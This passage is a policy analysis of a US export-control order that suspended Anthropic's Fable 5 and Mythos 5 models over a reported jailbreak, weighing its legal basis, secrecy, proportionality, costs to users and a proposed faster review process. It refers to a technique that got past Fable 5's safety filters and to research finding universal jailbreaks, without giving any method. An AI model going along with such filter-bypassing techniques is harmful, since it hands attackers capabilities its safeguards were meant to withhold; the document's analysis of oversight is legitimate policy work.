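BIS sometimes notifies a company in a private "is-informed" letter that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but the breadth of the Anthropic order is unprecedented.

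Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying that they might reach such services, but finds no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner.

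A more basic problem is that a person in Canada who uses Fable 5 never receives the model. They send a question and get an answer, while the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

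The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. The essay calls the government's probable reading "a considerable stretch". The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), judging the legal authority "plausible" although the facts were murky.

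The objection is strong for ordinary users and weaker for foreign employees who handle the model's weights. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. The government withdrew its controls a week later.

### Notice, reasons and proportion

Anthropic had some warning because officials had asked it to hold back the model, but its customers had none. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It found and checked a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. A developer that has to guess the government's concern may fix the wrong problem, and it cannot easily show that the government is mistaken.

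Some secrecy was justified, because publishing the technique would have helped attackers before Anthropic could block it. But Lutnick could have given the company the details in confidence, told the public what kind of ability was at issue, and stated what Anthropic had to do to end the suspension. Kessler told Congress that other departments did not have to approve such letters, so nobody outside Commerce had to check the reasoning. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

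The order was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, so a limit based on nationality would have left part of the risk in place. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that officials probably used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. Barring Anthropic's foreign employees may even have excluded some of the people needed to repair the filter.

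The suspension of Mythos 5 is especially hard to explain. Its users were vetted partners who already had fewer safeguards by design, so a way past Fable 5's filters gave them nothing new. The suspension took the model away from people who were repairing software. Although Mythos 5 was the more dangerous version, the government later restored it first, apparently because officials could name the organisations that would use it.

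The shutdown also stopped uses unrelated to hacking. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to an older model and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. CNAS lists a range of responses, including a repair, checks on users' identity and, as the most severe, a complete shutdown. The government skipped most of them, perhaps because Anthropic had already refused to act quickly.

Anthropic warned that no company could release a new model if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way. That is probably close to true. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious than narrow ones, in two of four leading models. Other models that could find the same flaws as Fable 5 faced no similar order. Just Security reports speculation that the government was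 singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Department of War. No public evidence proves this, but a written standard would have made it easier to test.

### What the shutdown cost

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every tool that called it and send the work elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig warned them to check their commitments to customers and rules on data before switching. Opus 4.8 was still available, which limited the damage for users who did not need the newest model.

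Security teams had fewer alternatives. The Washington think tank CEPA argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt defenders. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said that if defence was the aim, the government had "scored an own goal". Axios describes allied countries losing cyber capabilities.

Customers may now prefer models that no government can switch off. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to consider open models they can own, or to avoid the newest models. If many businesses choose open models, the next dangerous capability may be discovered in a model that nobody can withdraw.

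### The case for acting fast

On 12 June, officials could not have known how many of Mythos 5's capabilities the technique could unlock. If it had unlocked all of them, criminals might have used it against hospitals or banks within days. Anthropic could restore a suspended model in a day, but nobody could undo a successful attack. The company also had a commercial reason to play down the finding, so officials could not rely on its word alone.

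A calculation with made-up numbers shows how strong this argument is and when it stops applying. Suppose officials estimated a 5% chance that the technique would unlock the model's full abilities, and that attackers would cause $1 billion of damage a day if it did. The expected damage is $50 million a day. If a shutdown costs users $20 million a day, the officials should order one. Once tests lower their estimate to 0.1%, the expected damage falls to $1 million a day, and they should let the model return.

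Uncertainty can therefore justify suspending a model without a full investigation, but only for as long as the tests take. By the evening of the order, Anthropic had checked that GPT-5.5 could do what the report described. CAISI could probably have repeated that comparison within a few days and tried the technique on harder tasks, but Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

In its statement on the order, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of models by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

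Such a process could still be fast. An official could suspend the ability at once and give the developer written reasons within a day. The suspension would lapse after a week unless an independent laboratory had reproduced the finding and shown that the ability gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. The government would publish a summary as soon as that was safe, and customers would learn when to expect a decision. A difficult test may take longer than a week, so the laboratory should be able to ask for more time if it explains why.

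Congress would probably have to create this power, because export law was not written for it. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the President's June order.
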